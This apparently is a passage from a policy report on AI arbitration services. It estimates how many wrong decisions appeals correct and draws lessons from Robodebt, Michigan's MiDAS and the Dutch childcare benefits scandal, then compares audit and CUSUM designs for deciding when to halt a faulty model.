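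None of these sources estimates how many moderation decisions were wrong, so the data can't show what share of errors the appeals corrected. They do show that the formula sometimes needs a third factor, the chance that anyone carries out the new decision. The dispute bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. In User Rights' cases, TikTok handled the content as recommended almost 90% of the time, and Meta's platforms did so around 13% of the time. If only 13% of successful appeals in the running example led to a correction, appeals would fix fewer than 2 of the 134 errors.

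An arbitration award is binding, so someone who wins an appeal is in a stronger position than a Facebook user. But if escrow has already paid the other side, the winner may have to recover the money from them. A service can prevent this by holding the payment until the appeal deadline passes, but then every honest winner has to wait.

### Every award has a loser

Appeals against an insurer or a benefits agency can expose wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because people don't appeal decisions in their favor. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and appeals can't show how many of those they should have refused.

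In arbitration, someone has a reason to object to a mistake in either direction, because either the buyer or the merchant loses money when the model wrongly favours the other. Platform moderation is similar, because people can challenge decisions to leave posts up as well as decisions to remove them. Among the decisions it reviewed, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of those that left posts up and 52% of those that removed them. An appeal system open only to people whose posts had been removed would have missed the group of decisions with the higher overturn rate.

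This is an advantage for arbitration, but small stakes can cancel most of it. The loser of a $40 dispute has a reason to object, but the amount is too small to justify the effort.

Merchants also usually have more disputes than buyers. A merchant with hundreds a year knows the procedure, can reuse the same arguments and may notice that it has suddenly started losing late-delivery cases. A buyer with one dispute has none of these advantages. Suppose the 80 wrong late-delivery decisions fall equally on buyers and merchants, that 5% of the wronged buyers and 30% of the wronged merchants appeal, and that 80% of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct about 2 of the 40 errors against buyers and 10 of the 40 against merchants. The final results therefore favour merchants, even though the model's errors were split equally.

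Three organisations that monitor hate speech and similar content sent Hughes's centre more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up. In the disputes where the centre reviewed the posts, it sided with the organisations 68% of the time. A consumer association could be a similar repeat player for buyers, but it would first have to find them, which is difficult when the awards are confidential.

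### The case for charging a fee

Fees protect reviewers' time. In the running example, 72 appeals a week at two hours each take 144 hours, the work of about four people. If appealing were free and took one click, half of the 2,000 losing parties might appeal. The service would then need 2,000 hours a week, twice the time needed to review every draft before release. The same four people would have less than nine minutes for each appeal, and wronged parties would probably win less often.

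Free systems attract many inadmissible cases. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 of them as inadmissible, according to Eder and colleagues, and somebody had to read enough of each one to tell. A fee would encourage people to check the rules first.

A fee also filters out weak cases, because someone who expects to lose is less willing to pay. With fewer of these appeals to hear, reviewers wrongly overturn fewer correct decisions.

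But a flat fee filters appeals poorly. With a $50 fee, someone with a 90% chance of winning a $40 dispute won't appeal, while someone with a 1% chance of winning a $90,000 dispute has an expected gain of $900 and will. A fee of 10% of the disputed amount, refunded to anyone who wins, works better. Ignoring the time an appeal takes, it is then worthwhile for anyone with more than about a 9% chance of winning, whatever the amount. Time still deters small claims. If appealing a $40 dispute takes half an hour, worth $10, the threshold rises to 32%.

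Under Forethought's proposal, parties pay a small fee for an automated second look and a larger one for a human review. This keeps simple cases away from the human reviewers, but some wronged parties drop out at each stage. Suppose 12% of wronged parties pay for the automated stage, which corrects half of the isolated errors it reviews. Half of the remaining parties then pay for a human, who corrects 80% of their errors. Together, the two stages correct 8.4% of isolated errors, not far below the 9.6% for a direct human appeal. For a systematic failure, where the same model might repeat its mistake nine times out of ten, the figure falls to 5.5%, or about 4 of the 80 late-delivery errors.

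Platforms also discourage hopeless complaints by suspending people who keep making them. According to Maynard, they did this 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, with YouTube responsible for more than 1.5 million. This doesn't affect a user who complains once with good reason. But the platform decides which complaints are unfounded, and YouTube reversed only 9.6% of the decisions users complained about, compared with 46.2% at TikTok. YouTube's users may complain with less reason, or YouTube may be less willing to admit mistakes, in which case it suspended some people for complaining about decisions that were wrong.

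## Why did appeals not stop the large failures in public benefits?

A successful appeal corrects one person's result but can leave the faulty rule in use for everyone else. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, most of the people known to have appealed over the fault won, but the agencies kept making the same mistake in other cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, even people who appealed often lost, because the highest administrative court had approved the rule that harmed them. None of these schemes used a language model, and much of the trouble in the first two came from a simple division. But official inquiries later opened the files, so we can trace who found the fault and why the finding did not lead to a wider correction.

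### How averaging creates a false debt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office only had employers' totals for longer periods. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt combined the two. The software took a person's income from the tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked for evidence that the reported earnings were correct. Anyone who couldn't provide it received a demand for repayment.

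Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, then stops work and claims benefits for the second half. In this simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. The employer's return doesn't show that the job ended halfway through the year, so the software divides A$26,000 by 26.

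| | What the student earned | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The department also charged a 10% penalty, so the student would owe A$5,720 despite reporting everything correctly. The mistakes don't cancel out over the year, because the student wasn't claiming in the first half, when the average was below their real pay.

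Correct employment dates would have prevented this debt but wouldn't have helped a casual worker whose shifts changed from fortnight to fortnight. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

Officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually did so when the recipient agreed that their pay had been steady. They had reviewed only about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for records. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, extracts from the 2023 public inquiry, describes how the new scheme targeted some 867,000 possible overpayments and kept staff involvement to a minimum. Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for wages they had earned five years earlier.

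Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

The department had measured the problem before it started. In 2014 its staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's report later released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. That figure counts differences of any size, even a few dollars. The comparison was close to the blind audit that AI arbitration services lack today, but the department still went ahead. An in-house lawyer had also warned that year that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

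### The tribunal rulings

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided cases afresh. Its first tier held private hearings, normally without the department present, and didn't publish its decisions. Either side could then appeal to a second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

According to Kyrou (2024), *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the tribunal's then president, the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it from 2016 to 2022. The tribunal therefore questioned averaging in about 79% of these decisions, but it made only about one such decision for every 800 people affected. Others will have got their debts reduced earlier by sending in payslips, which would have given the department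 even less information about whether the method was lawful.

One of the clearest rulings came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission skipped two of his questions and didn't address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he reached the same conclusion four more times that year.

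The department could have appealed to the second tier if it thought Carney was wrong. Its lawyers advised that it had no grounds for a challenge, and it accepted his decision in that one case. But it kept averaging and didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, as Kyrou says it should have. In May 2018 the department was advised internally not to challenge another ruling, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

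Accepting defeat also cost the government little. The average debt was about A$4,070, so if the 431 debts were typical, writing them all off would have cost about A$1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the government was claiming. An appeal system that relies on the losing agency to challenge rulings against it will not work when accepting them costs so little.

The department justified carrying on by saying that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. This disagreement gave it an excuse to follow the decisions it preferred, but the inquiry found that the 114 favourable decisions hadn't considered the relevant law.

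The rulings also circulated poorly inside the department, and officials who never saw them had no reason to question the method. Kyrou reports the inquiry's finding that the department's secretary, its most senior official, was not told about them. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Poor circulation does not fully explain the failure, because the May 2018 recommendation shows that some people at the department understood the problem.

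### The other checks on Robodebt

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, looked into the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at the social services department, which was responsible for the benefits legislation, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Commission classed this as serious corrupt conduct but lacked the admissible evidence for a criminal case.

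The Ombudsman had a second chance in 2019 and drafted a section on whether averaging was lawful. According to the DFAT summary, the head of Human Services replied that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section. An outside reviewer who depends on the agency for documents and legal advice may repeat the agency's view of itself.

Carney had lost his place on the tribunal in September 2017. The inquiry didn't find enough evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Losing the position freed him to speak, and in April 2018 he published an article about the scheme's legal flaws. The article helped prompt the social services department to ask a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In an August 2018 draft, the firm advised that averaging as the scheme used it was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the draft finalised,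 and it left the scheme running for more than another year.

Lawsuits led the government to stop raising debts on averages alone before any judge had ruled on the method. A Ms Masterton challenged her debt in court in February 2019, and the department recalculated it within days. Deanna Amato sued in June. The inquiry found that the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. But to defend the lawsuits, the department needed proper legal advice. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped the practice in November, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling.

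Even the courts first approved a settlement on incomplete information. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved a class-action settlement of about A$112 million. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The public inquiry then uncovered more evidence, and in June 2026 Beach set aside the first settlement and approved a new one with A$475 million in compensation.

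The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. Kyrou explains that legislation for a new tribunal takes up these recommendations. The tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally consider when similar issues arise.

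Kyrou is confident that these powers would have exposed Robodebt in 2017. He is probably right about a case like Carney's, where one ruling set out the whole fault. He concedes that an agency could still settle a case to avoid a decision by the senior panel, although the president could warn ministers in the meantime. The new powers also depend on somebody noticing a pattern, which is easier when the fault is a formula than when a model gives slightly too much weight to one kind of evidence.

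### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made almost the same mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. Someone might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining seven. Spread evenly over all 13 weeks, those wages come to $600 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming.

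Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a major problem with importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

Claimants could appeal, but few did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 fraud cases from the period that were appealed and 62,784 that were not. Some people may not have known they needed to appeal. A 2016 state audit found that the agency had to do better at telling people why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds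 that poor notice kept people from appealing in time, and that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals.

The agency eventually reviewed the 62,784 unappealed cases and reversed about 44,000 of them. If 92% of the 4,955 appeals also succeeded, appeals produced about 4,560 of roughly 48,700 reversals, or 9.4%. This is a rough estimate, because the 92% is based on a second-hand figure of 8% for failed appeals, which may not cover exactly the same cases. The estimate happens to be close to the 9.6% in the worked example of the appeal formula.

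The agency should still have taken the appeals as a warning. If more than nine in ten fraud findings fail on appeal, something is probably wrong with how the agency makes them, even though people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But each hearing settled only one claimant's case. The wider review came later, after Congressman Sander Levin pressed for one.

The agency also had too little reason to look for errors. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a state fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature had just used $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

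### What Michigan's 93%, 85% and 44% mean

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its automated fraud findings were wrong. This figure comes from the first part of the state's review, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). By August 2017 the agency had finished the review, and the error rate for fully automated findings was lower.

| | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
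|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The figures add up, and they match the total of about 44,000 in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If the 22,427 cases in the first batch all belong to the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest. It may have started with the worst cases, or it may have changed how it sorted them. In May 2017 it said about 28,000 cases had some staff involvement, but by August only 22,589 were in the group referred to an investigator. For the automated findings as a whole, 85% is the better estimate of the reversal rate.

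Human involvement may explain some of the difference between the 85% error rate without it and the 44% rate with it, but we can't tell how much because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. If the software referred the cases with more evidence of fraud, the investigators would have had a lower error rate even if they had approved everything. The software might instead have sent them the difficult cases, in which case the difference understates how much they helped.

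A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. Fraud requires intent, and the agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. An arbitrator would say that the agency got the facts partly right, since some of the overpayments were real, but was wrong to conclude that they were fraud. That error matters a great deal to someone facing a fraud penalty.

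The interim results give more detail about what the investigators missed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%, and in 72% of those reversals the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. So about a third of all the cases with staff involvement were reversed after relying on this one faulty method. The other reversals made up only about 13% of the total.

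These results don't fully match the agency's later statement that most reversals were overpayments without intent. The May figures cover only part of the staff-assisted group, and some cases may have had both problems. But the results suggest that investigators handled isolated errors reasonably well and the systematic one badly. That would make sense if averaging was the agency's accepted practice, because an investigator who checked the division would have found that the software had done it correctly.

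The review also shows how much outcomes depend on who has the burden of proof. By then the US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging as proof that someone had worked while claiming, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which employers often failed to do. Claimants who had lost when they had to disprove fraud now won on the same quarterly figures, because the agency had to prove it. The reversals may also have cleared a few people who really had worked while claiming.

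MiDAS stopped deciding fraud cases by itself in August 2015, and staff took over. In early 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reached an agreement in a lawsuit over the automated cases and said it would keep postponing collection while an appeal was pending (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). Postponing collection spares people from paying while they appeal, but it does nothing for those who have missed the deadline. They had to wait for the agency's own review, which finished two years after the automated findings stopped and led to more than $20.8 million in refunds.

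### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved two separate faults, and the worse one was a legal rule, not the algorithm that accounts often blame. The first fault was in the risk-scoring model that the tax authority used from 2013 to select childcare benefit applications for officials to examine by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory.

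The second fault was how the tax authority treated parents who failed a check. It paid the benefit in advance, and parents later had to account for their childcare costs. *Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht* (van de Beeten and van de Beeten, 2021) explains that the authority took an "all-or-nothing" approach, which it based on the Childcare Act. A parent who couldn't account for part of the costs could lose the benefit for the whole year.

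Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parent pays €2,000, but can prove only €1,500 of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent has to repay the full €10,000. If the authority instead reduced the benefit in proportion to the unproven €500, the parent would repay about €417.

Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents officials examined, but a parent with a €500 gap would still have owed €10,000. A proportionate rule would have kept small gaps in paperwork from ruining parents, but foreign parents would still have faced unfair scrutiny under the biased model. Together, the two faults led to ruinous demands on tens of thousands of families, and the burden fell unequally.

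Parents could object to the tax authority, then go to a district court, and then appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court in these cases. Reviewers would normally decide whether the parent had accounted for the costs. They did not need to examine why the authority had picked that parent, so the discrimination in the model could stay hidden through every level of human review.

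The appeals did address the all-or-nothing rule, but the highest court sided with the authority. The court applied the rule from 2011 until October 2019, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. A parent with a good lawyer and an attentive judge would still lose, because the judge would apply the same rule as the authority. A low reversal rate would have been misleading here, and the authority could cite its victories as proof that it was right.

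Wider publication of the rulings might have ended the Australian scheme years earlier, but it wouldn't have helped Dutch parents. The Council of State's decisions were already public and influential, and they spread the strict reading to the lower courts.

In October 2019, while journalists and members of parliament were pursuing the affair, the court changed its position. It now required the authority to act proportionately when setting and reclaiming the benefit, according to Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the ruling affected hundreds of other pending cases. Parents whose cases had already closed had to rely mainly on later government compensation.

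A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the law had not compelled such harsh treatment, and that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals. The court then reviewed its own decisions in the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) and concluded that it could and should have changed its strict line earlier, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. This unusually frank admission came about a decade after the strict line began, and only after a political scandal had brought down the government.

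### Which of these failures could happen in arbitration?

Appeals failed in four ways across these schemes: information about the fault got lost, reviewers applied the same faulty rule, people had to prove the automated result wrong, and agencies ignored rulings against them. All four could happen in private arbitration, though not to the same degree.

The most likely reason is that information was lost. The first tier of the Australian tribunal was already much like an arbitration service, with private hearings and unpublished decisions that didn't bind later cases. Nobody outside the government could count the 431 rulings. If a different arbitrator hears each appeal over the late-delivery fault, nobody sees more than one mistake.

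The operator could count successful appeals without breaching confidentiality, because it only needs to know how many awards of each type its arbitrators have changed. But a customer can't tell whether the operator keeps this count.

Reviewers could also apply the same bad rule as the software, because arbitrators have to apply the parties' contract. Suppose a marketplace's terms say that a buyer who returns a laptop without its charger loses the whole refund. The software rejects the claim, and on appeal a human arbitrator rejects it too. A blind audit would find no errors, because both the software and the arbitrator applied the contract correctly. Consumer law might strike out such a term, but someone would first have to raise the point.

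An honest misreading can have the same result if the operator gives its model and its arbitrators the same guidance on a common clause. The highest court in the Netherlands could at least correct its own mistake for hundreds of pending cases at once, but arbitration has no equivalent court to correct mistakes on the merits.

The burden of proof should be less of a problem between businesses, which usually keep records and are arguing about recent events. A construction company can find last year's invoices more easily than a former student can find payslips from five years ago. Consumers are in a weaker position. If the software accepts a courier's "delivered" scan by default, the buyer has to prove that the parcel never arrived, and a human arbitrator who starts from the same assumption will reach the same result.

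An arbitration operator can't easily ignore the result of an appeal, since the new award binds the parties. But the Australian department also accepted individual defeats, and an operator could do the same without fixing its model. The operator has less reason to do this than the department had, because it is not a party and doesn't keep the disputed money, whereas Robodebt was supposed to produce budget savings. This difference shrinks if the operator depends on business from merchants who benefit from the model's fault.

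The merchants can also help keep the fault hidden. Pi and colleagues list strategic concessions among the ways institutions respond to people who challenge their AI systems, and the recalculation of Ms Masterton's debt looks like one. Suppose the late-delivery fault costs 40 buyers $200 each in a week, and two of them appeal. The merchants can refund those two a total of $400 before an arbitrator rules and keep the other $7,600. The two buyers then have no reason to continue, and the operator records two settled disputes and no reversals.

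## What should trigger a halt, and how fast can it work?

The best trigger for a halt is a blind audit that finds too many errors in one type of dispute. Depending on its design, a small weekly audit takes one and a half to four weeks, on average, to detect the late-delivery fault from the first section, and the service issues another 80 wrong awards in each of those weeks. Stock exchanges can halt trading within seconds because they react to public prices, but an arbitration service needs someone to decide cases again to find out whether its awards are wrong.

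### The parts of a halt

The operator has to choose a signal to watch and a threshold for halting. It must also decide who or what stops the system, how much of the service stops, what happens to pending cases, and what must be true before the service restarts.

| Signal | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a blind audit | Within days | Small samples miss faults, and auditors may share the machine's mistake |
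| Overrides by reviewers | The same day, if people review drafts before release | Reviewers miss errors and change some correct drafts |
| Complaints and appeals | Days to weeks | Most wronged parties stay silent, and an organised party can inflate the number |
| Reversals on appeal | Weeks | The fault keeps running in the meantime |
| A shift in outcomes | The same day | The cause may be a real change in the disputes |
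| Disagreement between models | Within minutes | Two models can make the same mistake |

The fastest signals don't require anyone to reread a file, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose buyers normally win 120 of the 200 late-delivery claims each week. If all 80 wrong decisions go against buyers, that number falls to about 40, and anyone checking the totals will notice. But if half the errors favour buyers and half favour merchants, the total stays near 120. A courier strike could also change the total even when the software is working correctly.

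The operator could keep the previous version running in the background and compare its decisions with the new version's. After the faulty update, the two would suddenly disagree on about 80 late-delivery claims a week. But the comparison can only reveal faults that the old version doesn't have, and even equally accurate models often disagree, as the two admissions models did.

An automatic rule is the fastest way to halt a system, and it doesn't depend on staff deciding to act. People who run a faulty system may know about the fault and carry on, as they did with Robodebt. But an automatic rule covers only the faults its designers thought of, so staff need a stop button too (EU law will require one from December 2027).

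Whether people can take over depends on how many cases the halt covers. If a human arbitrator needs an hour for each case, 200 late-delivery claims a week would take about five people, whom the operator might keep on call. All 2,000 disputes would take about 50, so a full halt would leave most parties waiting.

The operator can also stop payments while the software keeps issuing awards. This works best if escrow already holds the money for a period, such as until the appeal deadline passes. If the hold is two weeks and the halt comes at the end of the fourth week, the software will have issued 320 wrong late-delivery awards, but 160 of them will still be unpaid.

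Pending cases can wait, go to a person or go back to the previous version of the model. Waiting hurts the parties much more than the operator, so the rules should limit it, for example by sending any case that has waited ten days to a human arbitrator.

A restart condition can be too strict as well as too lax. If the operator must test the repaired model on 100 late-delivery cases and find no errors, a model with the normal 3% error rate would fail 95% of the time. If the rule allows up to five errors, the normal model would pass 92% of the time. A model that is wrong in 10% of cases would pass only 6% of the time, and the faulty model would almost never pass. The test should use cases that the engineers did not use to repair the fault.

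### An audit of 50 cases a week

Suppose auditors decide 50 random cases again each week, and the whole service halts if the machine got five or more of them wrong. Assume for now that the auditors are always right. The chance of exactly k errors in the sample is

P(k) = [50! / (k! × (50 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k)

where p is the share of all decisions that are wrong. The part in square brackets counts the ways to pick which k of the 50 cases are the wrong ones, and the rest is the probability of each of those ways. Before the update, p is 3%. Afterwards it is 6.7%, because 134 of 2,000 decisions are wrong.

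| Errors in the sample | Normal week (p = 3%) | Week with the fault (p = 6.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 33.7% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| 5 or more (halt) | 1.7% | 24.2% |

The rule gives a false alarm in 1.7% of normal weeks, or about once every 14 months. It detects the fault in 24.2% of the weeks when the fault is present, so detection takes just over four weeks on average (1/0.242). By then the service has issued about 330 wrong late-delivery awards. There is a one in nine chance that the fault is still undetected after eight weeks.

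Lowering the threshold to four errors is a weak solution because the service would detect the fault in 43% of weeks but have a false alarm about every 16 weeks.

### Sampling by type of dispute

The audit is slow because only about five of its 50 cases are late-delivery claims, and the other 45 can't reveal the fault. Suppose there are ten types of dispute, and the auditors take exactly five cases from each. They still see only five late-delivery claims, but they can now judge that type separately. The operator halts a type if three or more of its five cases were decided wrongly.

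The faulty model gets 40% of late-delivery claims wrong, so the chance of a halt in any week is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317

At a normal error rate of 3%, the same calculation gives a false alarm probability of 0.00026 for each type, or about 0.0026 across all ten. With the same 50 cases, the weekly chance of detection therefore rises from 24% to 32%, and the chance of a false alarm falls from 1.7% to about 0.3%. The operator also learns which type to stop.

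This works only if the errors are concentrated in one or a few case types. If the update had damaged every case with a scanned document, the errors would be spread across all ten types, and the operator would have to rely on the total again.

### Adding up evidence across weeks

Neither rule carries evidence over from one week to the next. Two wrong late-delivery awards out of five should worry an operator, and two more the following week should worry the operator a lot, but neither week reaches the threshold of three.

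Factories solved this problem with the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k), with S(0) = 0

Here x(t) is the number of errors in week t and k is an allowance that the operator subtracts every week. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't mask a new fault. The system halts when the score reaches a limit, h. In the formula given by the statistical software company JMP, the default k is half the shift that the user wants to detect. JMP measures the shift in standard errors, but the same approach works for counts. Five late-delivery cases contain an average of 0.15 errors in a normal week and 2 in a week with the fault. The midpoint between these averages is about 1.1, so k = 1 is sensible, and h = 2 gives few false alarms.

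If the auditors find two errors, then one, then two, the score rises to 1, stays there, then rises to 2, and the service halts late-delivery claims. The one-week rule would not have halted them.

The average wait takes two equations. Call it A when the score is 0 and B when the score is 1. With the fault present, a score of 0 stays at 0 with probability 0.337 and rises to 1 with probability 0.346. A score of 1 falls to 0 with probability 0.078 and stays at 1 with probability 0.259. In every other case the service halts. So

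A = 1 + 0.337A + 0.346B

B = 1 + 0.078A + 0.259B

which gives A = 2.3 weeks, compared with 3.2 for the one-week rule. False alarms become slightly more common, at one about every six years across the ten types instead of one every seven and a half.

The running score helps more with smaller faults. If the update makes only 15% of late-delivery awards wrong, the one-week rule takes 38 weeks on average to detect the fault and the running score takes 19. Maghsoodloo (2013) says in the university lecture notes *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* that the test is mainly used to detect gradual shifts. An arbitration service could well face such shifts, for example as more and more buyers learn that it accepts forged photographs.

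Taking a second sample is probably a better use of the auditors' time. Suppose they check five cases of each type and, if two or more are wrong, immediately check another 20 of that type. The operator halts the type if five or more of those 20 are wrong. In a normal week this adds fewer than two cases to the workload on average, because the auditors seldom need the second sample. The table compares the designs, assuming the auditors finish each week's sample that week.

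| Cases audited in a normal week | Halt when | False alarms | Average wait | Wrong late-delivery awards by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 5 or more are wrong | Every 14 months | 4.1 weeks | 330 |
| 5 of each type | 3 or more of one type are wrong | Every 7 years | 3.2 weeks | 250 |
| 5 of each type | The running score for one type reaches 2 | Every 6 years | 2.3 weeks | 190 |
| 5 of each type, and 20 more if 2 are wrong | 5 or more of the 20 are wrong | Almost never | 1.6 weeks | 130 |
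| 20 of each type | 5 or more of one type are wrong | Every 7 years | 1.1 weeks | 80 |

The last design needs 200 audits a week, four times as many as most of the others, and prevents about 50 more wrong awards than the second look. The wait is at least a week under every design because the auditors report only weekly. An operator that expects trouble after an update could audit daily for the first two weeks.

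### What a false alarm costs

If a false alarm stops the whole service for a week, about 1,940 parties with correct decisions wait unnecessarily. Stopping one type of case delays only 200 cases. Over the long run, false alarms delay an average of 34 cases a week with the first design in the table and about one case every two weeks with the second.

False alarms also affect how people treat the next alarm. If a real fault appears once every two years, the first design produces nearly two false alarms for every true one, so staff who assume an alarm is false will usually be right. With the second design, about four in five alarms are real.

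### When the auditors are wrong too

The example so far assumes that the auditors make no mistakes. In practice they may make the same mistake as the machine, for example because the operator gave both the same guidance on what counts as late. Suppose the auditors share the error in half of the affected cases. The machine still gets 40% of late-delivery claims wrong, but the auditors detect errors in only 20%. The chance that at least three of five cases look wrong falls from 32% to 6% a week, and the average wait rises from three weeks to 17. By then the service has issued nearly 1,400 wrong awards. If the auditors always share the error, they never find the fault, however many cases they check.

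Auditors who make different mistakes from the machine can cause false alarms. Suppose competent auditors disagree with 5% of the machine's correct awards, as they easily might when a contract says "reasonable time". The audit then shows an error rate of about 8% in a normal week, and a rule that halts the service at five errors out of 50 causes a false alarm in 36% of weeks. With five cases of each type and a threshold of three errors, false alarms occur in about 4% of weeks.

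An operator therefore has to run the audit for a trial period in normal conditions, measure how often the auditors and the machine disagree, and set the threshold above that rate. It can't use the machine's true error rate, which is unknown anyway. If the machine already has a fault during the trial, the operator will treat the fault's effects as normal.

### Why reversals arrive too late

Reversals are a strong signal. With the appeal rates from the earlier example, appeals normally correct fewer than one late-delivery award a week. After the update they correct about eight, an increase large enough to notice without a statistical test.

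But someone has to lose, file an appeal, and wait for a person to decide the case again. If the average party takes three weeks to file and the appeal takes two more, most reversals arrive at least five weeks after the wrong award, and the service has issued 400 awards by then. The slowest audit in the table takes four weeks on average, and the second look takes less than two.

The number of appeals filed is a faster signal than the number that succeed. At the earlier rates, late-delivery appeals would double from about 6.5 to 13 a week. But appeals can also double for other reasons, such as a new app that writes appeal letters. Reversals are still a useful check on the audit. If arbitrators keep reversing late-delivery awards that the auditors consider correct, the auditors may be making the same error as the machine.

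### How stock exchanges halt trading

Stock-market circuit breakers are the best-studied halts. American exchanges adopted them after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The current rules use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, a fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops all trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds.

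Market-wide circuit breakers can halt stock trading very quickly. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7%, enough to trigger a halt, on four days. The first three halts came within minutes of the opening, and the exchanges and some large trading firms later studied all four in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The system checks the index every second, and on 16 March it triggered a halt one second after the market opened, stopping trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds.

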